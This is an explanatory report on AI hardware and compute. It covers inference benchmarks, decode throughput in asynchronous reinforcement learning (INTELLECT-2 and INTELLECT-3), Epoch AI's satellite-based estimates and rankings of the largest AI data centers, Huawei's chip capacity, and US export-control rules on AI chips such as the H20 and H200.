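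### InferenceX: total output against speed per user

DeepSeek's output of 1,850 tokens per second per GPU depends on how fast it chose to answer each user. InferenceX, an open-source benchmark run by SemiAnalysis, therefore tests each chip at many settings. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* present the results as a curve that plots a GPU's total output against the speed for each user. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the hardware, which ranges from single H100s to full GB300 racks and includes AMD's GPUs. SemiAnalysis repeats the tests daily because the software keeps changing.

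Zhao and colleagues' calculation helps explain the shape of such a curve. With 64 users per GPU, each user gets at most 67 tokens per second, and the GPU produces about 4,300 in total. With 32 users, the messages are half as large, so each user gets twice the speed and the total stays the same. But the GPU has to read its experts at every step, however few users there are, and every message has a fixed delay. Below a certain number of users, the speed for each one therefore hardly improves and the total falls. Which of two chips produces more tokens in total can thus depend on the speed per user at which they are compared.

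Software can shift the whole curve. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) used InferenceX to track DeepSeek's next large model after its release and reported a hundredfold improvement in 26 days. That is too soon for new chips, so most of the gain probably came from software. In an earlier round of tests, SemiAnalysis found that AMD's GPUs could match Nvidia's in FP8 when both ran the same serving software with separate prefill and wide expert parallelism. An early benchmark result may therefore reflect the software more than the chip.

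Other teams have reproduced DeepSeek's arrangement on different GPUs. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a version that the developers of SGLang, an open-source serving program, ran on 96 H100s. Each server handled 52,300 input or 22,300 output tokens per second. The output rate works out to about 2,800 tokens per second per GPU, 1.5 times DeepSeek's figure, but the test used 2,000-token prompts, while DeepSeek was serving live traffic. DeepSeek's higher input figure probably includes prompts whose beginnings it had already processed and stored.

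In September 2025 the SGLang developers repeated the test on a GB200 NVL72 rack. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 13,386 output tokens per second per GPU, 4.8 times the H100 result, although memory bandwidth was only about 2.4 times as high. Some of the gain came from storing the experts in 4 bits. With 8-bit experts, the rack reached 9,087 tokens per second per GPU, 3.3 times the H100 result. Most of the remaining gain beyond the increase in memory bandwidth probably comes from the faster network, as Zhao and colleagues' calculation would suggest.

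### Decode inside a training run

In reinforcement learning, a group of GPUs called the trainer computes changes to the model's parameters. It uses several scored rollouts for each task and makes the better ones more likely. The next rollouts should come from the changed model. Generating rollouts is decode, and Zhao and colleagues describe it as a critical bottleneck.

In synchronous reinforcement learning, rollout generation and parameter updates alternate. The GPUs assigned to one sit idle while the other runs, and the trainer can't start until the longest rollout is finished. Asynchronous reinforcement learning runs both at the same time on separate GPUs. The disadvantage is lag, because the trainer learns from rollouts that an older version of the model generated.

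Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, used this method to spread a training run around the world. Prime Intellect kept the trainer for its 32-billion-parameter model in one trusted cluster, while outside contributors generated rollouts on their own GPUs. In the run with shorter answers, a batch went through these stages:

1. The trainer sent 62 GB of new parameters through relay servers, which took 14 minutes on average.
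2. The contributors generated rollouts, and Prime Intellect checked a sample of them. A full batch was ready about 22 minutes after the transfer.
3. The trainer used the batch to update the model, which took another 22 minutes.

The first two stages together took 36 minutes, longer than a training step, so the team let the rollouts lag two steps behind the trainer. The trainer then almost always had a batch ready. A 50 GB/s link inside a cluster could send the parameters in 1.2 seconds instead of 14 minutes, but that would have saved little training time because the trainer rarely had to wait.

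A contributor could cheat by running a smaller model, so Prime Intellect ran the finished text through the real model and compared the results. This check is up to 100 times faster than generating the text because it needs only prefill.

Before the main run, Jaghouar and colleagues trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters with different lags. It learned as well with a lag of up to four steps as with none. The model was small and the test used a short context of 2,048 tokens, so this is limited evidence for larger models. Prime Intellect later compared two training algorithms at a lag of eight steps, and training collapsed with one of them, so the tolerable lag depends partly on the algorithm.

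The team reports that rollouts used 4 to 4.5 times as much compute as training. This ratio more likely compares what the GPUs could have done at peak speed than the operations they actually performed. Decode uses only a small part of that peak capacity. Generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6, so if the ratio counted operations performed, the contributors would have had to generate at least 12 tokens for each one the trainer used. The software discarded tasks on which all the answers got the same score, but probably not enough to account for this.

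### INTELLECT-3 and its 60 servers

Prime Intellect trained its next model on a single cluster of 512 H200s, which have the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory. The model has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, first trained it on written examples using all 512 GPUs. For reinforcement learning they used 60 servers with eight GPUs each, and assigned 16 to the trainer and 44 to rollouts because this split gave the best throughput.

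Each step needed 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 tasks, and took about 1,500 seconds. The rollouts could be up to 65,536 tokens long, but many were much shorter, so Prime Intellect's software starts a new rollout as soon as one finishes. If the servers waited for the longest rollout to finish before starting new ones, they would spend the end of each step decoding only a few rollouts, with most of the GPUs' capacity unused.

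At 20 tokens per second, the longest rollouts would take 55 minutes, more than two steps of 1,500 seconds each. The servers pause mid-rollout to load new parameters and then continue the same text, so several versions of the model can contribute to one rollout. Without these mid-rollout updates, a step took more than twice as long. The software discards a rollout if more than eight versions contributed to it, which gives each rollout about three hours to finish.

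Using separate GPUs for the two jobs caused another problem. The trainer and the rollout servers run different software, which can give the same token quite different probabilities even when the parameters are identical. Senghaas and colleagues found that this mismatch could crash a run after several days. Their trainer ignores any token to which it assigns less than half, or more than five times, the probability that the rollout server assigned. The problem might be larger for companies that generate rollouts on another type of chip, as Google plans to do with the TPU 8i.

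Software for combining training and serving is now widely available. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) presented open-source programs that could serve V4 and train it with reinforcement learning on the day DeepSeek released it in April 2026.

Public supercomputers are starting to run such jobs too. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the training of two open models on Alps, a Swiss machine with four GPUs per node, and calls asynchronous reinforcement learning "a new class of workload" there. The main run for the 70-billion-parameter model used 512 nodes, or 2,048 GPUs, the same number used to train DeepSeek's V3. The 8-billion-parameter model used 256 nodes. The team's reservation grew from about 150 nodes to 600, which was too few for both runs to operate at full size at the same time. The team shared these nodes with related projects, and for part of the period it trained only at night and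 on weekends.

### What counts as training compute

Generating rollouts is an inference workload because it doesn't change any parameters, but it also counts as training in the sense that a company does it only to improve the model. INTELLECT-3's reinforcement learning therefore used 480 "training GPUs" if you include those that generated rollouts, and 128 if you don't. The larger number is better for estimating what the model cost, while the smaller is the number of GPUs that had to work in step with each other.

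Rollouts occupy 73 percent of the servers but account for only a quarter of the operations if the trainer uses every generated token. Each GPU in the trainer would then do about eight times as much useful arithmetic per second as a GPU generating rollouts. The difference is smaller if the software discards many rollouts. An estimate of training compute that counts only the trainer's operations would leave out most of the hardware.

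Only the trainer needs a tightly connected cluster. Its 128 GPUs each hold a share of the parameters, gradients and optimizer values, so they have to exchange data throughout every step. Senghaas and colleagues tested the network before each run and searched for servers with faulty connections, because one slow server would delay the rest.

The 44 rollout servers don't have to communicate with one another. In 16-bit form, the model takes up 212 GB and fits in one server's 1,128 GB of memory. The team first used a standard method that coordinated the servers, but total output soon stopped growing as they added more. When they ran each server independently, output rose in proportion to the number of servers.

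Each rollout server needs a new copy of the parameters once per step. Sending 212 GB every 1,500 seconds requires 0.14 GB/s, less than 0.3 percent of what a 50 GB/s link can carry, so the rollout servers could easily be in another building. At the speed of INTELLECT-2's internet transfers, the parameters would take 48 minutes to arrive. That delay of about two steps might still be acceptable.

Larger models need more GPUs connected to each other. If a company generated rollouts with a model like V3 in DeepSeek's arrangement, each group of 144 GPUs would need a fast network to reach the model's experts, but the groups would still be independent of each other. Suppose a company used 100,000 GPUs for reinforcement learning and divided them in the same proportion as Prime Intellect did. About 27,000 would train the model, and the rest would form roughly 500 decode groups. The company could describe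 all 100,000 as working on one training run, even if none of its networks could support a synchronous run on more than 27,000 of them.

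## Epoch AI's ranking of the largest data centers

Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. Outsiders can rarely find out how a company has connected its GPUs or how many of them share a training run, but the size of a site is easier to estimate. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI covered 99 AI data centers, and the largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee.

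Epoch treats buildings as one data center if they are close together (usually less than 10 km apart), run AI hardware and have the same hardware owner or operator. The buildings don't have to be networked together. A data center in the ranking may therefore hold one training cluster, several clusters, or only machines that serve users.

### From cooling fans to IT power

From above, an AI data center looks like a warehouse with rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. The cooling units are the best guide to its size, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a statistical model that uses the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It estimates how much heat a unit can remove from features such as its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. Epoch then calculates:

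IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. When Epoch estimates it from a data center's cooling capacity, it divides that capacity by a correction factor, because the cooling also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. To get the power of the whole facility, Epoch multiplies IT power by 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. A company that announces a "1-gigawatt" data center could mean either IT power or the power of the whole facility. If it means the whole facility, the computing equipment might get only about 700 megawatts.

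One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which corresponds to about 212 megawatts.

Epoch has also compared the model with other estimates of IT power, such as those from known chip counts, and the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of those estimates. This is a weak test, since Epoch had adjusted the model to fit the same data. More generally, Epoch estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time.

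Larger errors happen when Epoch misidentifies the equipment. It once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no visible cooling fans, so the model doesn't work for them.

Permits and company statements help in such cases, but they have problems too. An air quality permit lists the backup generators, whose total capacity often matches the site's peak power but is increasingly lower at the largest sites. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six estimates between 139 and 190 megawatts of facility power per building and chose 147. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also recommends checking permits and company publications against images, though its author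 had worked on Epoch's project.

### From IT power to H100-equivalents

If Epoch knows the type and number of chips, it calculates the site's H100-equivalents (H100e) directly:

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit speed per chip / 1,979 teraFLOP/s

The 1,979 teraFLOP/s is the H100's dense FP8 speed. For the first part of Colossus 2, the company's stock market filing lists about 110,000 GB200s and 210 megawatts of "compute power". At 5,000 teraFLOP/s per GPU, the result matches the one in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026):

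110,000 × 5,000 / 1,979 = about 278,000 H100e

Each GB200 therefore counts as 2.53 H100s. The same number of ordinary B200s would come to 250,000 H100e, using SemiAnalysis' peak figure of about 4,500 teraFLOP/s per B200. Epoch treats the 210 megawatts as the power of the GPU servers and adds 14 percent for other computing equipment. This brings the IT power to 239 megawatts, or 2.2 kilowatts per GPU.

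For most sites, Epoch doesn't know which chips are installed, so it infers the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, for example, it assumes a mix of two TPU generations. It then estimates the number of chips by dividing the site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. An error in the power estimate carries over to the number of chips, and a wrong guess about the chip type adds further error.

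Meta's cluster of about 83,000 GB200s, which is probably part of Prometheus, offers a way to check this method. Ardestani and colleagues give its IT power as 150 megawatts. Epoch assumes about 1,140 H100e per megawatt for Prometheus, which would give an estimate of 171,000 H100e for the cluster. Its GPUs are actually equivalent to 210,000 H100s, so the estimate would be nearly a fifth too low, because Meta runs its GPUs below full power.

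H100e measures only arithmetic speed, so it is a better guide to training than to serving. One of Groq's LPUs counts as only 0.6 H100e, although it reads its memory 45 times as fast as an H100. Epoch bases the measure on 8-bit speed without sparsity because it believes most frontier training runs use that format.

### Record holders since August 2024

In June 2026 Epoch AI published a history of the largest data centers by computing capacity:

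| Date | Data center | Owner | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion | Google | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 |
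| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |

Epoch fitted an exponential trend to these records and found growth of 3.3 times per year, or a doubling about every seven months. It expects its capacity estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value, and its dates to be within three months, 80 percent of the time.

To see how much such errors matter, Epoch changed the data at random 1,000 times and refitted the trend each time. The growth rate was 2.3 times per year at the 5th percentile, which means doubling every ten months, and 5.1 times per year at the 95th, which means doubling every five. Over two years, the lower rate would make the record 5 times as large and the higher rate 26 times. Epoch calls the range illustrative and doesn't treat it as a confidence interval.

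Electric power has grown more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power has doubled every ten months, growing by a factor of about 2.3 per year. The remaining factor of 1.4 per year comes from chips that do more arithmetic per watt.

Colossus 2 took the lead in June 2026 with about 1.1 million H100e, and the latest estimate of its size is 1.475 million. The trend from the earlier records gives about 1.4 million for the end of November, so growth has continued at nearly the same pace. Growth may now pause, because Epoch forecast in June that no site would be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. After that, Epoch expected two sites with about 3.5 million H100e or more, QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion, to bring the record back to the trend.

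### Did Prometheus pass New Carlisle?

New Carlisle is a data center in Indiana where Amazon runs its Trainium2 chips for Anthropic. Its first seven buildings held nearly 500,000 chips in October 2025, according to the head of AWS. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) puts their computing power at 300,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Four more buildings raised the total to 471,000 H100e in December. Prometheus then moved into first place with 490,000, before another five buildings raised New Carlisle's total to 686,000 in March 2026.

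Prometheus led New Carlisle by only about 4 percent. If each estimate could be off by a factor of 1.3 in either direction, Prometheus could have had 377,000 to 637,000 H100e and New Carlisle 362,000 to 611,000. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there was about a 55 percent chance that Prometheus was really larger. Its lead also lasted just 24 days, while the dates are uncertain by three months.

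Epoch's dates for New Carlisle depend partly on rules of thumb. Amazon's buildings have no outside cooling fans, so Epoch uses the state of their roofs and generators to estimate when they began operating. For the two newest buildings, it assumed that operation would begin five months after the roof was finished, then added four months because equipment next to the buildings was incomplete.

Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026), updated in October, lowered the site's estimated computing capacity for January through May to 419,000 H100e. The earlier estimates had apparently counted some of Meta's tents too soon. In May the tents looked complete from above, but construction was still going on around them and at the gas power plant that was to supply them.

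An infrared drone video from August 31 showed that four of the six tents near the plant were running, since only their roof vents were bright. The turbines in operation made up 69 percent of the plant's capacity, which is consistent with four of six tents running. Epoch estimated the whole site's capacity at 536,000 H100e on that date.

In the revised figures, Prometheus never passed New Carlisle. The February estimates, 419,000 for Prometheus and 471,000 for New Carlisle, are close enough that there is about a one in three chance that Prometheus was larger that month. New Carlisle's lead is much more certain from March on. Epoch's May figure of 760,000 for Prometheus was too high by a factor of 1.8, well outside the stated error range. About one estimate in five should fall outside that range, so a single case doesn't prove that it is too narrow.

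This correction affects the growth rate less than the ranking, because each record has only a small effect on the trend, while a modest error at one site can change which company is first. Without the two Prometheus records, the same kind of fit gives growth of 3.5 times per year instead of 3.3.

### How the yardstick changes the order

The table gives Epoch's figures for the five largest data centers at the end of November 2026. The last column uses Epoch's flat rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

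| Data center | H100e | IT power | H100e per MW | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 1,180 | $47 billion |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 1,240 | $31 billion |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 790 | $39 billion |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 770,000 | 676 MW | 1,140 | $26 billion |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 769,000 | 636 MW | 1,210 | $24 billion |

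New Carlisle is second by power but third by peak speed, because its Trainium2 chips do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's newest GPUs. A few days earlier, on November 27, Epoch AI listed New Carlisle first by power, with 1,037 megawatts against 946 for Colossus 2, and Colossus 2 first by computing capacity. Epoch then raised its estimate for Colossus 2 by about a third, which put it first by both measures.

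Prometheus is ahead of Fairwater Atlanta by only 1,000 H100e, or 0.1 percent, and this lead depends on a forecast. In estimating 770,000 H100e for Prometheus, Epoch assumed that two gas power plants were fully running by November 30, based on documents about their schedules and drone images taken in September.

New Carlisle would probably rank first by chip count. Its first 16 buildings have 686,000 H100e, which is about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips if 500,000 of those chips equal 300,000 H100e. SemiAnalysis' *Amazon's AI Resurgence* projected just under a million chips at Amazon's largest campus. Colossus 2 has about 580,000 GPUs if all of them are similar to its first ones. A company can therefore advertise a higher chip count by using slower chips.

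Epoch assumes that every site costs $26 billion per gigawatt for computing equipment and $12 billion per gigawatt for construction, so its cost ranking is always the same as its power ranking. The cost ranking can't show, for example, whether Amazon saves money by designing its own chips. A ranking by actual spending could be quite different, but it would require the companies to publish what they paid.

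The order changes again when sites are ranked by planned capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Fairwater Wisconsin first, with 2,263 megawatts of planned IT power in 2028. New Carlisle is second with 1,925 megawatts, and Colossus 2 is only fifth with 1,531.

The ranking also depends on whether nearby sites are counted as one data center. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes a ranking that groups nearby campuses and puts Google's sites around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio, in the top two places. That ranking includes ordinary cloud computing as well as AI. Epoch lists Google's New Albany and Columbus sites separately, with about 210,000 and 220,000 H100e in June 2026. Together they would have been slightly larger than Prometheus in the revised figures for May.

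### A gigawatt of Chinese chips

TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (July 2026) reported that the Chinese AI company Z.ai had finished a site for training its GLM models and that part of it was already operating. The report, which cites Bloomberg, does not give the type or number of chips. By power alone, the site would be among the largest in the world.

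The computing capacity of Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, could be much lower. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) excludes the northern of the campus's three zones, where the buildings have too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. The cooling equipment on four buildings in the other two zones could support 286 megawatts.

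Three of these buildings appear to be running. One satellite image shows water vapor above a cooling tower, and another shows colored "ghosts" of the fans, which appear when fans move while the satellite takes the picture. Epoch assumes that only about 76 percent of the racks are occupied, the rate reported for the wider Horinger development area, which leaves about 170 megawatts for the three buildings.

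Cottier and Bye estimate from Huawei's sales over time that the buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C counts as 0.76 H100e, compared with about 2.5 for Nvidia's B200 and B300. Their estimated total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The top of that range is less than a tenth of the latest figure for Colossus 2.

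The figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) work out to about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with 1,180 at Colossus 2. An Ascend chip at Horinger needs about 70 percent as much power as a GPU at Colossus 2, but a 910C has only 30 percent of the peak speed. US export controls are a major reason for the difference, and Epoch AI notes that Huawei still depends on older manufacturing processes. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* reports a similar gap between complete systems. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 draws 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, and needs about 2.3 times as much power for the same amount of computing.

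If Z.ai's site had 1 gigawatt of IT power and the same mix of chips as Horinger, it would have about 480,000 H100e when full. With Nvidia GPUs at the density of Colossus 2, it would have nearly 1.2 million. The completed site would be third in Epoch's November ranking by power but outside the top five by computing capacity. If the gigawatt includes cooling, the estimate based on Horinger's chip mix falls to about 340,000.

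Newer chips would not necessarily raise the total. Huawei plans to install its Ascend 950 in another Horinger building, and Epoch expects this to add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100e, or about 270 per megawatt. The number format may be part of the reason. Epoch accepts the peak speed for either 8-bit integers or FP8. The 950 series supports FP8, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, but the 910C's rating appears to be for integers, which are less useful in training. An H100e of 910C chips may therefore be less useful for training than an H100e of Nvidia GPUs.

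H100e may understate how well the Chinese chips perform at inference. Tech Buzz China argues that Nvidia's advantage is greatest in training and that Huawei is more competitive in inference limited by memory bandwidth. Z.ai intends to use its site for training, where the Chinese chips are at a larger disadvantage.

### Missing sites and unknown uses

Epoch AI's latest estimate, from December 3, is that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the first 13 sites at about 15 percent of the total in late 2025. By March 2026 the share was 26 percent, or 5.2 million H100e out of 20.2 million.

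Low coverage matters less for the top of the ranking than for estimates of how much computing each AI developer has. Epoch looks for the largest sites first, and much of the missing capacity is probably in smaller ones, while a developer may rent from many small sites. Epoch could still miss some large sites because it focuses on the United States, and it thinks its history of record holders probably lacks at least one entry.

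Even for a site it knows well, Epoch often can't tell who uses which part. Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2. If they shared it equally, each would have about 490,000 H100e, far less than the 818,000 at New Carlisle, where Anthropic is the only listed user. The largest data center would then give none of its users the largest amount of computing at one site. (The separate dispute over Colossus 2 concerns how many of its GPUs were running and whether they formed one cluster.)

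The figures also describe what a site could do at full power. Epoch estimates that average power consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Satellite images can't show whether the chips are training models or serving them, since the cooling fans turn the same way for both. Synchronous training causes rapid power swings that might distinguish it from serving, but an image taken every few months can't capture them.

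For these reasons, Epoch warns that the largest data center is not necessarily the largest training cluster, even if a network connects all its servers. Prometheus may be an example. The interruption figures for Muse Wonder's pretraining suggested that the run used very roughly 47,000 GPUs, or about 119,000 H100e, while Epoch's revised estimate for all of Prometheus in the first half of 2026 is three and a half times as high.

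## Nvidia's H20 and the US export limits on computing speed

The US government mainly uses peak arithmetic speed to decide which AI chips companies can sell to China. Epoch AI ranks data centers by the same measure. Nvidia designed its H20 to stay under the US limits. The chip has only 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed but about 20 percent more memory bandwidth, so it is slow at training but fast at decode.

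### Total processing performance

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted AI chips in October 2022. At that time a chip needed a license only if both its arithmetic and its links to other chips were fast. Nvidia kept the arithmetic and slowed the links, which led to chips such as the H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3. A year later BIS dropped the test of link speed, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains. The new rule used "total processing performance" (TPP) instead:

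TPP = peak speed in teraFLOP/s × bits per value

The H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The 16-bit figures give almost the same result (989 × 16 = 15,824), so a company can't lower a chip's TPP by quoting its speed in another format. TPP is nearly the same measure as Epoch's H100-equivalents (H100e), since dividing a chip's 8-bit TPP by 15,832 gives its H100e.

A data center chip needs a license for China if its TPP is 4,800 or more, which is 30 percent of an H100's, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* describes a lower tier that starts at 2,400 for most chips and at 1,600 for chips with a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without the density test, a company could sell many small, fast chips that were each under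 the limit.

The H20's TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, less than half the main limit and just under the lower tier's TPP threshold. A chip with that TPP would still fall in the lower tier if it were smaller than 740 square millimeters, because its density would exceed the limit of 3.2. The H20 uses the H100's design, which measures about 814 square millimeters, with 41 percent fewer cores, so its density is only 2.9.

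The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose these limits with training in mind. Export Compliance Daily quotes the bureau's explanation that the lower tier covers chips "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". But BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also expresses concern about China's "development and deployment" of AI models, and deployment depends on memory bandwidth, which TPP does not measure.

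### The H20 beside the H100 and H200

The table includes the H200, a later version of the H100 with more and faster memory. Except for the H20, the table's figures come from Nvidia's specifications, halved where they assume sparsity. The H20's figures come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*, because Nvidia doesn't appear to have published a datasheet for it. The last three rows apply the earlier calculations for the example model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters.

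| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FP8 speed (teraFLOP/s) | 1,979 | 296 | 1,979 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| H100s by speed | 1 | 0.15 | 1 |
| H100s by bandwidth | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Decode, one token for one user | 21 ms | 17.5 ms | 15 ms |
| Prefill, 2,000 tokens | 141 ms | 946 ms | 141 ms |
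| Batch at which arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters | 295 | 37 | 206 |

Guru3D's *NVIDIA introduces new product line for China adhering to US export regulations* lists the H20's scale-up network at 900 GB/s, the same as the H100's and more than twice the 400 GB/s of the A800, an earlier chip for China. When BIS stopped using link speed as a criterion for its export limits, Nvidia could restore the faster links and reduce computing speed instead.

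### How much the slow arithmetic matters

In decode, the H20's advantage depends on the number of users and the length of their contexts. Suppose a company serves the example model to users with 32,000 tokens each. A server with eight H20s can hold 133 of them, and one with eight H100s can hold 108. Either server needs about 24 ms to read its full memory, so the H20s produce about 5,500 tokens per second and the H100s 4,500. But with 1,000 users who have only 2,000 tokens each, the arithmetic takes the H20s about 60 ms per step. The H100s finish a step in 15 ms and produce four times as much. (These estimates leave out network delays.)

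The H20 takes nearly seven times as long as an H100 to do prefill. A company with both kinds of chips could use the H100s for prefill and send the KV caches to the H20s for decode.

Pretraining has the same problem as prefill. A company would need about 110,000 H20s to match the 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3 at the same MFU. At $12,000 each, the price in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores*, the H20s would cost $1.3 billion. If they failed as often as the GPUs in Meta's Muse Wonder runs, a failure would interrupt training every 26 minutes instead of every 2.9 hours. A large company could afford this, but it would be a very inefficient way to train a model.

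Reinforcement learning is different because much of the work is decode. Prime Intellect used 44 H200 servers to generate rollouts for INTELLECT-3 and 16 to train on them. If memory bandwidth were the only limit on the rollouts, 53 H20 servers could generate as many as the 44 H200 servers, with a total TPP of 1.0 million instead of 5.6 million. Replacing the 16 training servers would take 107 H20 servers.

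Published measurements are less informative than these calculations. Wccftech reports that the H20 was 28 percent slower than the fastest H100 in one synthetic test that didn't involve a language model. Comparing the H200 with the H100 is more useful because they have the same arithmetic speed and TPP. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* finds that the H200 produces "materially better" tokens per second in memory-bound decode, which is consistent with its 43 percent higher bandwidth.

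### Memory bandwidth enters the rules

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed in a filing to investors that the requirement also applied to any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The requirement let the government restrict a chip that was useful for serving without lowering the TPP limit. Three months later the Trump administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, as Becher (2025) reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

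In January 2026 the government went further and opened a path for the H200. BIS had been reviewing applications for such chips under a "presumption of denial", which meant that it would normally refuse them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips that meet both of these conditions:

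- a TPP below 21,000, or about 1.3 H100s by speed
- total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, or about 1.9 H100s by bandwidth

The H200 meets both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both, at about 36,000 and 8,000 GB/s. Exporters must also report a chip's interconnect bandwidth, but the rule doesn't limit it.

Moving from the H20 to the H200 helps training much more than serving. A Chinese company that replaced its H20s with the same number of H200s would get 6.7 times the arithmetic speed but only 1.2 times the memory bandwidth. A government worried mainly about training would therefore have more reason to object to the H200 than to the H20.

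The bandwidth limit also has a gap, because it covers only DRAM, the type of memory in HBM, and not SRAM on the chip. Groq's LPU has a TPP of about 9,600 and reads its SRAM at 150 TB/s, so it appears to meet both limits. The current LPU probably doesn't qualify anyway, because the rule applies to chips that were already on sale in the United States in January 2026.

Under case-by-case review, the total TPP of a chip's exports to China can't exceed half that of its shipments to US customers, and an independent US laboratory has to test samples from each shipment. Buyers have to prevent military users from accessing the chips remotely. Cloud companies that buy the chips also need BIS's permission to share the weights (the parameters) of models trained on them with any customer not named in the license.

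### Renting chips in other countries

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could go abroad to rent chips that Nvidia wasn't allowed to sell it. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion that cloud computing was not an export. BIS later made an exception only for training. Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes a policy statement that companies could need a license to export chips if they knew a cloud customer would use them to train AI.

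The new rule, which took effect on November 19, covers both uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the rule aims to prevent access to enough computing power for "training or running" advanced models. The rule requires a license for chips going into any data center in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a total TPP of 12 million. Data centers already above it have 90 days to get a license to continue.

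The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 757 H100s or H200s, or 300 GB200s (roughly four NVL72 racks). The 512 H200s that trained INTELLECT-3 total 8.1 million TPP, so a Chinese company could still rent a cluster of that size. The 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek's V3 total 32 million. The same run would take about five months on 757 H800s instead of two, so the threshold would slow a run like V3's but not prevent it. Training a much larger model on a cluster under the threshold would take years.

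By this measure, an H100 and an H200 count the same, although the H200 is better for serving models. H20s may not count at all, because the rule applies to chips that meet the Bureau of Industry and Security's definitions for total processing performance and performance density, and the H20 falls just outside them. If they don't count, a data center could serve Chinese customers from any number of H20s.

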